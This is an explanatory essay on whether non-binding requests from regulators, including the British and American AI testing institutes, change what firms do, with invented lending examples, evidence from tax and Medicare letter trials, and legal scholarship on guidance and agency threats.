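# Do non-binding requests from technology regulators change what firms do?

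## What a non-binding request is, and who makes one

A non-binding request is a request from a regulator or other public body that a firm can legally refuse. Financial supervisors, medicines agencies, media regulators and, since 2023, the government institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence all make such requests. A financial supervisor may ask banks to hold back a dividend, a medicines agency may ask a manufacturer to withdraw a batch, and an AI institute may ask a developer to hand over a model for testing before the public can use it. The practice is old and common, partly because asking takes an agency little effort. It is harder to establish whether these requests change what firms do, since a firm that complies may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

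The words "by refusing" at the end of the definition matter because officials often ask a firm to stop something that a statute already forbids, or arguably forbids. The firm has no separate duty to obey the request, so it commits no offence by refusing, but a court may still find the underlying conduct unlawful.

### From a speech to an order

In an invented example, a lender called Larch makes instant loans through a phone app, and a lending authority worries about customers who borrow in the middle of the night. The authority and its government have several tools, listed here in rough order of formal force.

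| Instrument | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | An official voices a worry or a wish in public, to an industry at large | The authority's chair tells a conference that she dislikes loans made at three in the morning |
| Private call | An official puts the wish to one firm directly, often leaving no record | The chair rings Larch's chief executive and says she hopes night lending will stop |
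| Guidance | A published statement of how an agency reads the law or what it expects, without the force of a rule | The authority publishes its view that a lender can rarely check affordability, as the statute requires, in under a minute |
| Supervisory letter | A letter from a supervisor to a firm it examines, often confidential, stating concerns or expectations | After an inspection, the authority writes to Larch's board that its night-time checks are weak and that it expects a plan within 30 days |
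| Requested pause | A request to stop, delay or limit an activity for a time | The authority asks Larch to make no loans between midnight and six for three months while its staff study defaults |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a firm, usually at a government's invitation, that no law enforces as such | Larch and five rivals sign a minister's pledge to end night lending |
| Binding order | A command under a statutory power, with a penalty for disobedience | The authority prohibits Larch from lending at night and can fine it for each loan it makes |

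Only a formal order is binding. Jawboning is an American term for informal government pressure on a firm, in public or in private, in place of a formal order. It is usually done through speeches and phone calls. A request to pause can come by phone, by letter or in a speech. It has its own row because the firm has to give something up at once and outsiders can often see whether it did.

In a voluntary commitment, the firm itself makes the public statement. If Larch breaks its word, a consumer protection agency might still pursue it for deceiving customers, but nobody can enforce the pledge itself. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball reported the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety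 commitments*, that the companies had promised internal controls and independent audits within a system that remains self-regulatory.

The table ranks requests by legal form, which is a poor guide to how much pressure they put on a firm. A bank's chief executive may take a short call from the official who decides on the bank's licence more seriously than a pledge she signed in public.

### What the law makes of a request

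US law distinguishes guidance from legislative rules. To make a legislative rule under powers from Congress, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. An agency can issue guidance without the comment procedure or the waiting period, but guidance has no legal force of its own. The Congressional Research Service, in *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), divides guidance into interpretive rules, in which an agency states how it reads a statute or regulation, and policy statements, in which it states how it means to use its discretion, for instance which violations it will pursue first. Lawyers widely agree that policy statements are not binding, but they agree less about interpretive rules.

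Courts consider what an agency document does, even when the agency calls it non-binding. The Environmental Protection Agency once instructed its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review the document because it compelled no company to do anything, state permit authorities could ignore it, and the agency could not base an enforcement action on it. The same court agreed to review the agency's guidance on air pollution monitoring, despite a standard disclaimer that it was non-binding, because state authorities had to fix deficient monitoring terms in the permits that companies needed to operate. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, called the inquiry into whether such documents are binding "quite difficult and confused". Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges also decide for themselves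 what ambiguous statutes mean, and give the agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning merits.

Firms may still feel bound by a non-binding request. The Congressional Research Service describes a complaint that agencies treat their own guidance as binding and so coerce firms into following it. A milder version of the complaint is that firms come under pressure to follow guidance even when the agency does not intend to pressure them.

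European Union law is more explicit about the status of non-binding requests and has a more detailed procedure for them. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, recommendations have "no binding force", although national courts must take them into account when they interpret the law. The three European financial authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) use a procedure known as "comply or explain". When one of them issues a guideline or recommendation, national supervisors and firms must make every effort to comply, and each national supervisor has two months to state whether it will and, if not, why. The European authority then makes any refusal public. A national supervisor that agrees to comply may include the recommendation in its own demands on firms, over which it does have power.

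A British "Dear CEO" letter is a supervisory letter that the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority sends to the chief executives of all the firms in a line of business. The regulator usually publishes the letter, which sets out the failings its staff have seen and what it expects firms to do about them. The letter creates no new rule, but the firms are already bound by general principles broad enough to cover most of what it might mention, including a duty to deal with their regulators openly and cooperatively. The regulator can also demand documents, require an outside review at the firm's expense, or restrict the business the firm may do. Ignoring the letter is not itself a breach, but a chief executive who does so can no longer claim not to have known about the regulator's concerns.

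### Why a regulator asks when it might order

The most obvious reason to make a request rather than a rule is speed. An agency can issue or withdraw guidance faster than a rule and with fewer staff, and a phone call is faster still. An agency may also prefer a request when it is unsure of the facts. To order Larch to stop lending at night, the authority would need findings that could survive a challenge, and it may not yet know whether night borrowers default more often than other borrowers. A three-month pause would give it time to find out, and it would have no rule to repeal if the worry proved groundless.

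Asking also keeps an agency out of court, at least for a while. American judges have often held that a challenge to a policy statement must wait until the agency applies it to someone, and a firm that agrees to a request has little to sue over. Critics see evasion in this. On their account guidance lets agencies escape both public comment and the attention of Congress. Others, the Congressional Research Service notes, have answered with empirical research indicating that agencies do not use guidance to avoid scrutiny. (When American officials press a firm to suppress speech, the constitution sets limits of its own.)

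Some regulators and governments make requests because they have no power to give orders, or fear the consequences of taking that power. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that the United States and China dominate the development of such models, so Britain could lose access to them if it made rules alone.

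A little evidence suggests that access is a real concern. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain has no statute on frontier AI, so the British figure cannot show what a testing law would do. The higher EU figure is at most a hint of such a law's effect.

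### The AI institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without the power to compel developers. It focuses on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It mainly asks developers to allow pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its general release.

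The British government set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with similar bodies and credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), says in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, that more than 100 technical specialists work there. The specialists ask developers for early access to models to identify dangerous capabilities and test the safeguards.

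Developers can decline AISI's requests. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including that there is no statutory power to obtain models, no duty on developers to report incidents, and no power to restrict or halt a release. It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

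AISI has no legal right of access to models, so the government has to work to keep even the access AISI already has, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as under threat. In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous weeks with the labs and the US government, at a gathering the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland and then at the United Nations in New York, "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He reported that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

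AISI relies on requests for now, but the law may change. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the aim is to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it much more broadly, as giving wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and punish those who refuse. On that reading, a developer could fall within the law because an energy company or a data centre relies on its model. But a month after the amendment, the Commons committee still listed the power to obtain models as missing, and Reynolds later spoke against mandatory testing.

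Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The center is still better known by that name, but NIST's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name probably changed because of a presidential order for the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which Open Magazine covers in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

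CAISI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards, assesses foreign models, and represents American interests against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, an unusual duty for a body that resembles a regulator. None of these tasks includes the power to delay or block a release.

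OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert reported that the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings and information sharing to encourage "voluntary product improvements". It put the number of evaluations to date at more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. Developers choose whether to take part in testing, and if CAISI tells them about a weakness, they also choose whether to fix it.

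The White House and Congress have shown little interest in changing this. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine note that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share certain models up to 30 days before release, but expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. (The same lawyers say the British institute has "direct oversight" of frontier models, which the Commons committee's account contradicts.) The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) places the centre under a title headed "voluntary" standards and evaluation. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a text that would let the Commerce Secretary study moving the centre and recommend any additional authority.

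### Who can punish a refusal

Larch's lending authority and AISI may word their requests equally politely. If Larch refuses, though, the authority can respond with an order, a fine or a more suspicious inspection team. The backstop is the binding measure that a regulator or legislature could use after a refusal. The lending authority can use its backstop itself. If an AI developer refuses a request from AISI, AISI can complain to ministers, who can ask Parliament for a law, but that may take years and the law may never pass.

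CAISI is a less clear case. It cannot punish anyone either, but it sits in a department that also administers export controls, inside a government that buys a lot of software. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials will use early access to models to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A developer's lawyers will ask the same question, and their answer will depend on how likely they think it is that another part of the government would act against a firm that displeased CAISI. Bank supervisors can act against banks themselves, so a high rate of compliance among banks does not by itself predict a high rate among AI developers.

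## How to measure whether a request changed anything

Suppose the lending authority in the invented example writes to 100 lenders of about the same size and asks each to stop lending between midnight and 6 a.m. Ninety-six reply, and 90 stop. The authority will probably publish the 90% figure, which is accurate but doesn't show how much of the change the letter caused or whether night borrowers are any better off. Reports on such requests often treat four different results as one.

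| Result | What it takes to establish it | Night lending |
|---|---|---|
| The firm replied | The authority's correspondence | 96 of 100 lenders answer |
| The firm did what the authority asked | Records of conduct, preferably from someone other than the firm | 90 stop lending at night |
| The firm did it because the authority asked | An estimate of the counterfactual: what the firm would have done had nobody asked | 60 would have stopped anyway, so the request stopped 30 |
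| The harm fell | A measure of the harm, covering everyone who might cause it | Half the lending that those 30 gave up moves to other lenders, which leaves a fall equal to the night lending of 15 |

A firm complies only if it does what the authority asked, so a polite reply or a promise doesn't count. If 90 of 100 lenders stop lending at night after an authority asks them to, some might have stopped anyway. Estimating how many requires a comparison with similar lenders the authority never contacted. If 60 of 100 such lenders stopped in the same months because too many night borrowers had defaulted, the estimated effect of the request is 90 minus 60, or 30 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 41 points.

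Displacement occurs when an activity moves from firms that comply to firms that refused or were not asked. If half the lending moves, the net effect is 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15. (Customers of the other 60 lenders also go elsewhere, but they would have done so without the request.) This calculation holds only if a night loan does the same harm whoever makes it. If the displaced borrowers go to unlicensed lenders whose loans do twice the harm, the net benefit is zero, even though the authority can truthfully report 90% compliance.

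### Errors that inflate or hide an effect

Regulators tend to ask for what they expect to get. An official who dislikes refusals will first ask firms what they would accept, then word the request to suit them. Compliance is then high but the effect is small, because most firms were about to act anyway. Interviews for *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*, a trial of feedback reports to doctors about their prescribing, suggest how common this may be. All the doctors interviewed said they had already intended to review their patients' medicines before the report came, though some thought the report had strengthened that intention. They may have said this to look good.

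The public record leaves out confidential requests, and this can bias a count of firms' responses in either direction. Refusals will be overrepresented if the authority goes public only after a firm has refused in private, and underrepresented if it announces only its successes.

Compliance may also be temporary. A lender that stops for three months and then resumes has honoured a request for a three-month pause, but not a request to stop. A researcher who checks only once, soon after the letter, cannot tell a temporary stop from a lasting one.

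An activity can move within a firm as well as between firms. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied companies in Ecuador that the tax authority had notified about revenue missing from their returns. The companies raised their reported revenue to match the authority's figures, which looks like full compliance. But they also reported higher deductible costs, which were harder for the authority to check, and these offset most of the increase in revenue.

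A request can also change what uncontacted firms do, and it will then look less effective than it was if those firms serve as the comparison group. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Uganda designed to detect this. Sellers and buyers there each report the same sale for value-added tax, and the tax authority sent letters about sales where the two reports disagreed. Firms corrected 23.8% of those discrepancies, fourteen times the rate where neither side had received a letter. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter. A study that used those sellers as its comparison group would have missed much of the effect.

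### Finding a fair comparison

One way to measure a request's effect is to compare the change at firms that received it with the change at firms that did not. Suppose the lenders that the authority contacted went from 1,000 night loans a week to 400, while the others went from 800 to 600. Subtracting the second drop (200) from the first (600) gives an effect of 400 fewer loans a week. Studies of American guidance on leveraged lending (loans to companies that already have heavy debts) compare closely supervised banks with other lenders in this way.

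The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the request. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months, but this does not prove that they would have continued to. The assumption is weakest when a regulator picks out the firms that worry it most. Displacement also distorts the estimate. A loan that moves from a contacted lender to a comparison lender counts as a fall in one group and a rise in the other, so the estimated effect is twice the amount that moved, even though total lending has not changed.

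Researchers can also compare a firm's earlier plans with its later conduct. This design suits cases with only one or a few firms, and it works best when the firm committed to a plan before it knew a request was coming. For example, researchers studying the 2020 requests that European banks hold back dividends can start from the payouts many banks had already announced. However, plans also change for other reasons, and banks had good reason to change theirs in 2020 because of the pandemic. A firm that expects a request may even announce an ambitious plan so that it can scale the plan back when the request comes.

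Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. If the authority randomly chooses which lenders receive a letter, the two groups will differ only by chance, and any later difference too large to be chance must come from the letter. Regulators rarely do this with requests to large firms, but tax agencies and health insurers have done it with thousands of small firms and doctors.

### Letters and visits from the US tax agency

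American employers withhold taxes from wages and pass them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Heard it through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues) reports on a trial with 12,172 employers that an IRS algorithm had marked as at some risk of falling behind on these payments. In January 2015 the agency sent a letter to 4,069 of them, sent an officer to the premises of 4,209, and left 3,894 alone. The letter pointed out that the firm's deposits had fallen and explained its duties and the possible penalties. Officers gave similar information in person. Firms that the algorithm still marked as risky three months later got the same treatment again.

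In the quarter after the first contact, 58% of the firms the IRS had not contacted paid some tax. A letter raised the share that paid by 3 percentage points, and a visit raised it by about 13. An agency with no comparison group might have reported that 61% of firms paid after receiving its letter, even though the letter accounted for only 3 of those 61 points.

Payments in all three groups had been falling for a year before the trial, and they partly recovered afterwards even among firms that the IRS never contacted. Regulators usually step in when a problem looks worst, and such problems often improve without intervention. Anyone who simply compares the figures before and after would wrongly credit the regulator with that improvement.

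A visit brought in an extra $3,686 per firm in the first quarter and $1,652 in the fourth, or about $10,200 over the year. The letter's effect on the share of firms paying anything was no longer detectable after one quarter, and the letter never detectably raised the average amount paid. A letter cost $4 and a visit $220, and Boning and colleagues conclude that both paid for themselves. The evidence for visits is solid, but the estimate for letters is $322 a year, with a margin of error of around $2,900 in either direction. Boning and colleagues also could not rule out that some firms had paid early what they would otherwise have paid after the study ended.

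Visits affected other firms too. Four quarters later, firms that shared an individual tax preparer with a visited firm were paying an extra $243 each, probably because preparers had passed on the news. There were about 23 such firms for each visited one, so over the year the combined effect on them was 1.2 times the effect on the visited firm. Letters had no comparable effect.

The choice of measure also changed the result. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in a working paper also titled *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, reported from the same trial that a letter raised payments by 34%, or about $13,000 per firm in the first quarter. The later version puts the increase at $94, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The working paper used the logarithm of each payment plus one dollar. On that scale, going from nothing to $10,000 is a rise of 9.2, while going from $10,000 to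 $20,000 is a rise of only 0.7. The 3-percentage-point rise in the share of firms paying anything is therefore enough to produce nearly the whole effect (0.03 × 9.2 is about 0.28, and the measured effect was 0.29). The letter prompted a few firms to pay something, but there is no good evidence that it raised much money.

### Medicare's letters to heavy prescribers

In 2014 Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, identified 1,525 doctors and other clinicians whose prescribing of opioids, stimulants and other tightly controlled drugs averaged about five times that of their peers. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) covers 1,518 of them, excluding seven who had died. Medicare sent 760 of these clinicians one letter, which compared their prescribing with that of their peers in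 words and graphics and mentioned no penalty. The other 758 received no letter.

Over the next 90 days, the letter made no detectable difference. The average clinician in the comparison group accounted for 461 prescriptions, and the best estimate was that the letter had added 3.5. The trial was large enough to rule out a fall of more than 1.4%, so the result is good evidence that the letter did very little.

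The postal service returned 131 of the 760 letters, and Medicare resent them to corrected addresses over the following two months. Sacarny and colleagues kept those clinicians in the analysis because an agency that relies on letters will always have some bad addresses. The returned letters cannot explain the result, though unopened letters might explain more of it. Even if none of the 131 clinicians ever saw a letter, the largest fall among the others that is consistent with the data is about 1.7%.

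Medicare then tried a firmer approach with quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to agitated patients with dementia. The trial covered 5,055 primary care doctors, roughly the top 5% of prescribers. Between April and October 2015, Medicare sent half of them three letters saying that they prescribed more than their peers and that it was reviewing their prescribing. The other half received letters about an unrelated regulation. The warning letters cut quetiapine prescribing substantially for at least two years.

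Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues later traced what happened to these doctors' patients with dementia, more than 340,000 people, in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (2024). Among those living at home, the letters reduced the days of quetiapine per quarter by 15%, and the reduction lasted throughout the follow-up of nearly four years. In nursing homes the reduction was 7% and came mostly in the first year and a half. The letters may have had less effect there because nursing homes also influence what residents take.

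Harnisch and colleagues also looked for displacement, meaning switches to other antipsychotics. They detected none, but the evidence is much stronger for patients at home than for those in nursing homes. Patients at home received 1.5 fewer days of quetiapine per quarter and at most about 0.3 more days of other antipsychotics. In nursing homes, quetiapine use fell by 0.7 days per quarter, and the data are consistent with a rise of up to 0.9 days in other antipsychotics, which would more than offset the fall.

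The letters changed what doctors did, but there is at most weak evidence that they benefited patients. Studies have linked antipsychotics in dementia to falls, strokes and earlier death, so prescribing less should help. Patients' health did not detectably worsen and hardly improved. The quarterly death rate among patients at home was about 0.1 percentage points lower, but this was one of many outcomes, and Harnisch and colleagues did not correct for testing so many.

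The words "under review" may have made the difference between the two trials, but Medicare had also changed the drug, the group of doctors and the number of letters. Comparison with peers has a mixed record in general. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, reports that it improved prescribing in four out of seven.

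### What doctors and small employers can show about large firms

None of these trials included a large company. The median employer in the IRS trial had 14 staff, and the largest tenth had 67 or more. Visits raised more money from that tenth than from the smallest employers, but this is weak evidence of how a bank with 50,000 staff would respond.

Small firms may also react to letters for reasons that do not apply to large ones. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, a trial with more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay, letters about audits raised tax payments. The pattern of responses suggested that firms reacted out of fear rather than by weighing the odds of an audit. In *The 100 Million Nudge*, Holz, List and colleagues found large effects in the Dominican Republic from messages that drew attention to prison sentences or to the public naming of tax evaders. Such a letter may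 worry a shop owner who reads it alone more than a large company, which gives it to a legal department that already knows the penalties and can estimate the risk.

The requests also differ. The employers already owed the tax, so the IRS was reminding them of a binding duty. Medicare was asking doctors to use their own judgement differently, but it could audit them. Both agencies had enforcement powers to fall back on, which AI safety institutes mostly lack. Doctors also lose little income by writing fewer prescriptions, while a company may lose a great deal by delaying a product.

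Some of the differences suggest that effects could be stronger in large firms. A supervisor who meets a bank's managers every month is more like an IRS officer making a visit than an IRS letter, and visits worked far better than letters. Large firms also expect to deal with the same regulator for years. The effect sizes in these trials are therefore a poor guide to the effect on a large firm, and could be too high or too low. The lessons about method still apply, especially the need for a comparison group and for measurements on more than one date.

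Even a perfect experiment may be inconclusive when there are few firms. Suppose an institute picks five of ten AI developers at random and asks them to delay a release. All five delay, and so do three of the five it didn't ask. If the request had no effect and eight of the ten were going to delay anyway, there would still be a 22% chance that the two developers that didn't delay were both in the group that wasn't asked.

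An institute could learn more by randomising within a firm. If it found 40 weaknesses in one developer's models, it could randomly choose 20 to raise in a meeting, raise the rest in writing, and count how many of each the developer fixed. It would still report all 40. The institute would learn which way of asking works better, but not what the developer would have fixed unasked. Some spillover between the two groups is likely because the same engineers might handle both.

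## Why a firm does what it could refuse to do

A trial can measure a letter's effect without explaining why firms comply, so researchers have mostly had to ask the people involved. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight fields of American regulation. The interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About half of the people worked in industry, a quarter were career officials, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. Parrillo started with contacts at a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and asked each person who else knew the subject.

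Interviews are a good way to learn how guidance works in practice, but they cannot show how many firms follow it. People may also misdescribe their motives. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pressed American television networks to adopt a "family hour" suitable for children. The free-expression centre CELE recounts in *Towards a regulatory threats comparative research agenda* that network executives denied feeling pressured. A judge who saw the evidence concluded that government pressure was a substantial cause of the policy, though an appeals court later vacated the decision. Parrillo let his interviewees stay anonymous, which should have made them franker. Industry lawyers who resent guidance might exaggerate the pressure, but some of industry's critics described it similarly.

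### Approval, goodwill and the compliance department

Parrillo found four main reasons firms follow guidance: they need the agency's approval for something, they want to keep a good relationship with it, some of their staff favour compliance, and they fear an enforcement case.

The pressure to comply can be overwhelming when a firm needs permission to sell its product. The general counsel of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline told Parrillo that if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says "jump", a company seeking approval asks "how high?" Even a delay may hurt the applicant. American carmakers cannot ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and a wait of a year or two would let a competitor get ahead. Paper mills also occasionally need emissions permits, but a mill that applies on time can keep operating under its old permit while it waits.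 According to a former senior EPA official, mills push back harder than carmakers do.

Pesticides offer an even closer comparison, because the firm, the agency and the product stay the same and only the agency's leverage changes. Before the EPA registers a new pesticide, the manufacturer does whatever studies the agency's guidance suggests. Registration is usually permanent and hard to cancel, so if the EPA asks for something afterwards, an official said, the manufacturer can reply, "thanks, we're not interested".

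Banks care about their supervisors' goodwill because they see them often. Examiners commonly visit about once a year, and the largest banks have them on site all year. The rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, and each bank wants examiners to treat its mistakes as honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official therefore advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "only guidance". Another interviewee estimated that a bank would not antagonise its supervisor over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million.

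The people who handle guidance at a firm often have their own reasons to follow it. Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments whose main asset is their relationship with the FDA, and a lawyer who had worked at the agency said that their staff see disagreement with the FDA as "failure". Many compliance officers in banks are not lawyers and do not care whether an instruction comes from a rule or guidance. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember a colleague ever asking whether they could ignore a piece of guidance.

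A firm that fears an enforcement case has to consider how likely the agency is to catch it, what the case would cost even if the firm won, how likely it is to lose, and how bad the penalty would be. An executive at a drug manufacturer described multiplying the probability of enforcement by the damage to the business. Large fines can matter less than they appear to, because the company pays them rather than the executives who made the decision, and they are often small next to its revenue. Exclusion from Medicare is far more serious, and has closed hospitals. The effect of bad publicity also varies. In accounting fraud cases, companies have lost about seven times as much market value as they eventually paid in penalties and damages, presumably because investors and customers stop trusting them. In pollution cases, where the victims are mostly outsiders, the loss is only about as large as the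 penalties.

All four reasons are weak for most employers that deal with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. It approves nothing in advance, has so few inspectors that the average workplace can expect a visit about once a century, and often issues fines of only $3,000 to $5,000. A man who had worked there for 29 years said that the average construction company or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all". (AI safety institutes cannot approve or block a product either, but they deal repeatedly with a handful of large firms.)

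Comparing the FDA with OSHA cannot show which reason matters most, because the two agencies differ in so many ways. The evidence on OSHA is also weak, since several interviewees said that nobody really knows how many employers follow its guidance. The pesticide example is more convincing, although it rests on one official's account.

Nicholas Parrillo told a House committee that the coercive effects of guidance are powerful in some circumstances but "far from universal" and usually unintended (*Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, 2018). He blames most of the pressure on the statutes Congress wrote rather than on officials trying to coerce firms.

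### Compliance without much to fear

Ming Hsu Chen, a law professor who has studied civil rights guidance, objects in *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance* that Parrillo mostly describes self-interest and leaves out cases of strong compliance despite weak enforcement. She points to schools that follow federal guidance on sexual harassment and on pupils' language needs, and to companies that exceed environmental guidance to protect their reputations. Values can also lead to defiance, as when some American cities refused to help with federal immigration enforcement even though they risked losing federal money.

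These examples are not equally strong evidence. Schools depend on federal funds that the Department of Education can in principle withdraw, so they have something to fear even if the department rarely acts. A company that protects its reputation is still serving its own interests. The cities are good evidence that values can outweigh money, but cities, unlike firms, do not lose customers to rivals.

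Still, some of Parrillo's interviews suggest that Chen is partly right. The organisations that certify organic food see protecting the integrity of the label as a goal they share with the Department of Agriculture. A lawyer who represents employers said that they take safety guidance seriously "if somebody will die". Parrillo may therefore undercount compliance where enforcement is weak.

He does not necessarily undercount the effect of asking. A union safety director told him that OSHA's recommended practices had little impact on big companies because they were already "ahead of OSHA". A request could still matter to a well-meaning firm that did not know what good practice was, but even such a firm may not act on it. Medicare's first letter to heavy prescribers, which mentioned no penalty, had no detectable effect.

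### Threats in place of rules

If firms comply partly because they fear something worse, a regulator might use that fear deliberately. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended the practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). He used "threats" to mean warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency signals that it may act against some conduct. He thought they were most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A rule made at that stage would turn guesses into law that might last for decades, while waiting would leave the industry without oversight at a critical time. He argued that a threat avoids both problems. Wu found threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where the agency knows enough to write a sensible rule.

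His main example was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had authority over the matter.

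Jerry Brito, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, saw this as an example of what is wrong with threats. Powell had announced the principles on his own authority, with no rulemaking. In *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (2014), Brito argues that Wu presents a false choice between a bad rule and no oversight. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start making a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. In an emergency, it can use a faster procedure. An agency that makes threats instead avoids the procedures meant to restrain it, and a firm may give up something legal.

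Brito gives a second example from the Federal Trade Commission, which wrote to 78 retailers in January 2010 about clothes sold as bamboo. The letters threatened action against anyone selling mislabelled rayon, but it is not clear that the agency had evidence against the recipients. Its staff were only "concerned" that the clothes might be rayon. Brito is troubled that a warning letter can stop an activity before the agency knows the facts, which Wu saw as an advantage.

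The FCC's record supports Wu on speed. The agency did not open a formal inquiry until three years after Powell's speech, and it took another three to adopt binding rules. Brito replies that the agency could have started the inquiry sooner, but even a prompt inquiry would have taken longer than a speech. Brito is more persuasive on the risk of error. Wu recommends threats when an agency knows least, which is also when it is most likely to stop something harmless. Even if the agency soon withdraws a mistaken threat, the firm may not recover. Brito describes a toy manufacturer that went out of business after threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

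Both men assume that threats change what firms do, but the FCC's experience suggests that a threat with a doubtful legal basis may work well only until it reaches a firm with enough at stake to sue. Madison River settled quickly for a small sum. When the FCC later tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a much larger company, Comcast went to court and won in 2010 because the agency lacked jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service.

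Political scientists also argue that an industry's self-regulation works when the state could credibly impose a law instead. Some call this the "shadow of hierarchy". In *Ruling by bullying* (2026), Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte reviews studies of American environmental and securities regulation, which found that firms are more likely to adopt some voluntary schemes when officials press them. Firms are also more likely to join environmental schemes when the authorities are serious about enforcing existing laws. Álvarez Ugarte suggests that a threat carries more weight once officials have taken a step towards regulation, such as holding a hearing or publishing a policy paper.

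Álvarez Ugarte notes that firms often make concessions to weaken the case for a law. Firms that join a voluntary scheme therefore have reason to do just enough to satisfy officials, and less reason to keep doing it once a law becomes less likely.

### The firm's sum

Most of these motives fit into one inequality. A firm complies when

C < pS + R + B

C is the cost of complying, including sales lost to rivals. If the firm refuses, p is the chance of binding action and S is what that action would cost it. R is the value of the regulator's goodwill, and B is the firm's own gain from complying.

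Suppose the lending authority asks only Larch, the invented lender, to stop lending at night. Complying would cost Larch 40 (all figures are in millions), partly because its customers would borrow from rivals. Larch thinks there is a 20% chance that the authority would respond to a refusal with measures costing it 100. It also values the authority's goodwill at 5 and expects to save 10 on bad loans if it complies. The expected benefit of complying is 0.2 × 100 + 5 + 10 = 35, which is less than 40, so Larch refuses. If the authority asks Larch's rivals too, and Larch expects them to comply, it expects to lose fewer customers. Its cost falls to 25, which is less than 35, so it complies.

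| Request | C | pS + R + B | Larch's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to Larch | 40 | 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 | Refuses |
| To Larch and its rivals | 25 | 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 | Complies |
| To Larch and its rivals, with no backstop | 25 | 0 + 5 + 10 = 15 | Refuses |
| Only to Larch, with p raised to 0.3 | 40 | 30 + 5 + 10 = 45 | Complies |

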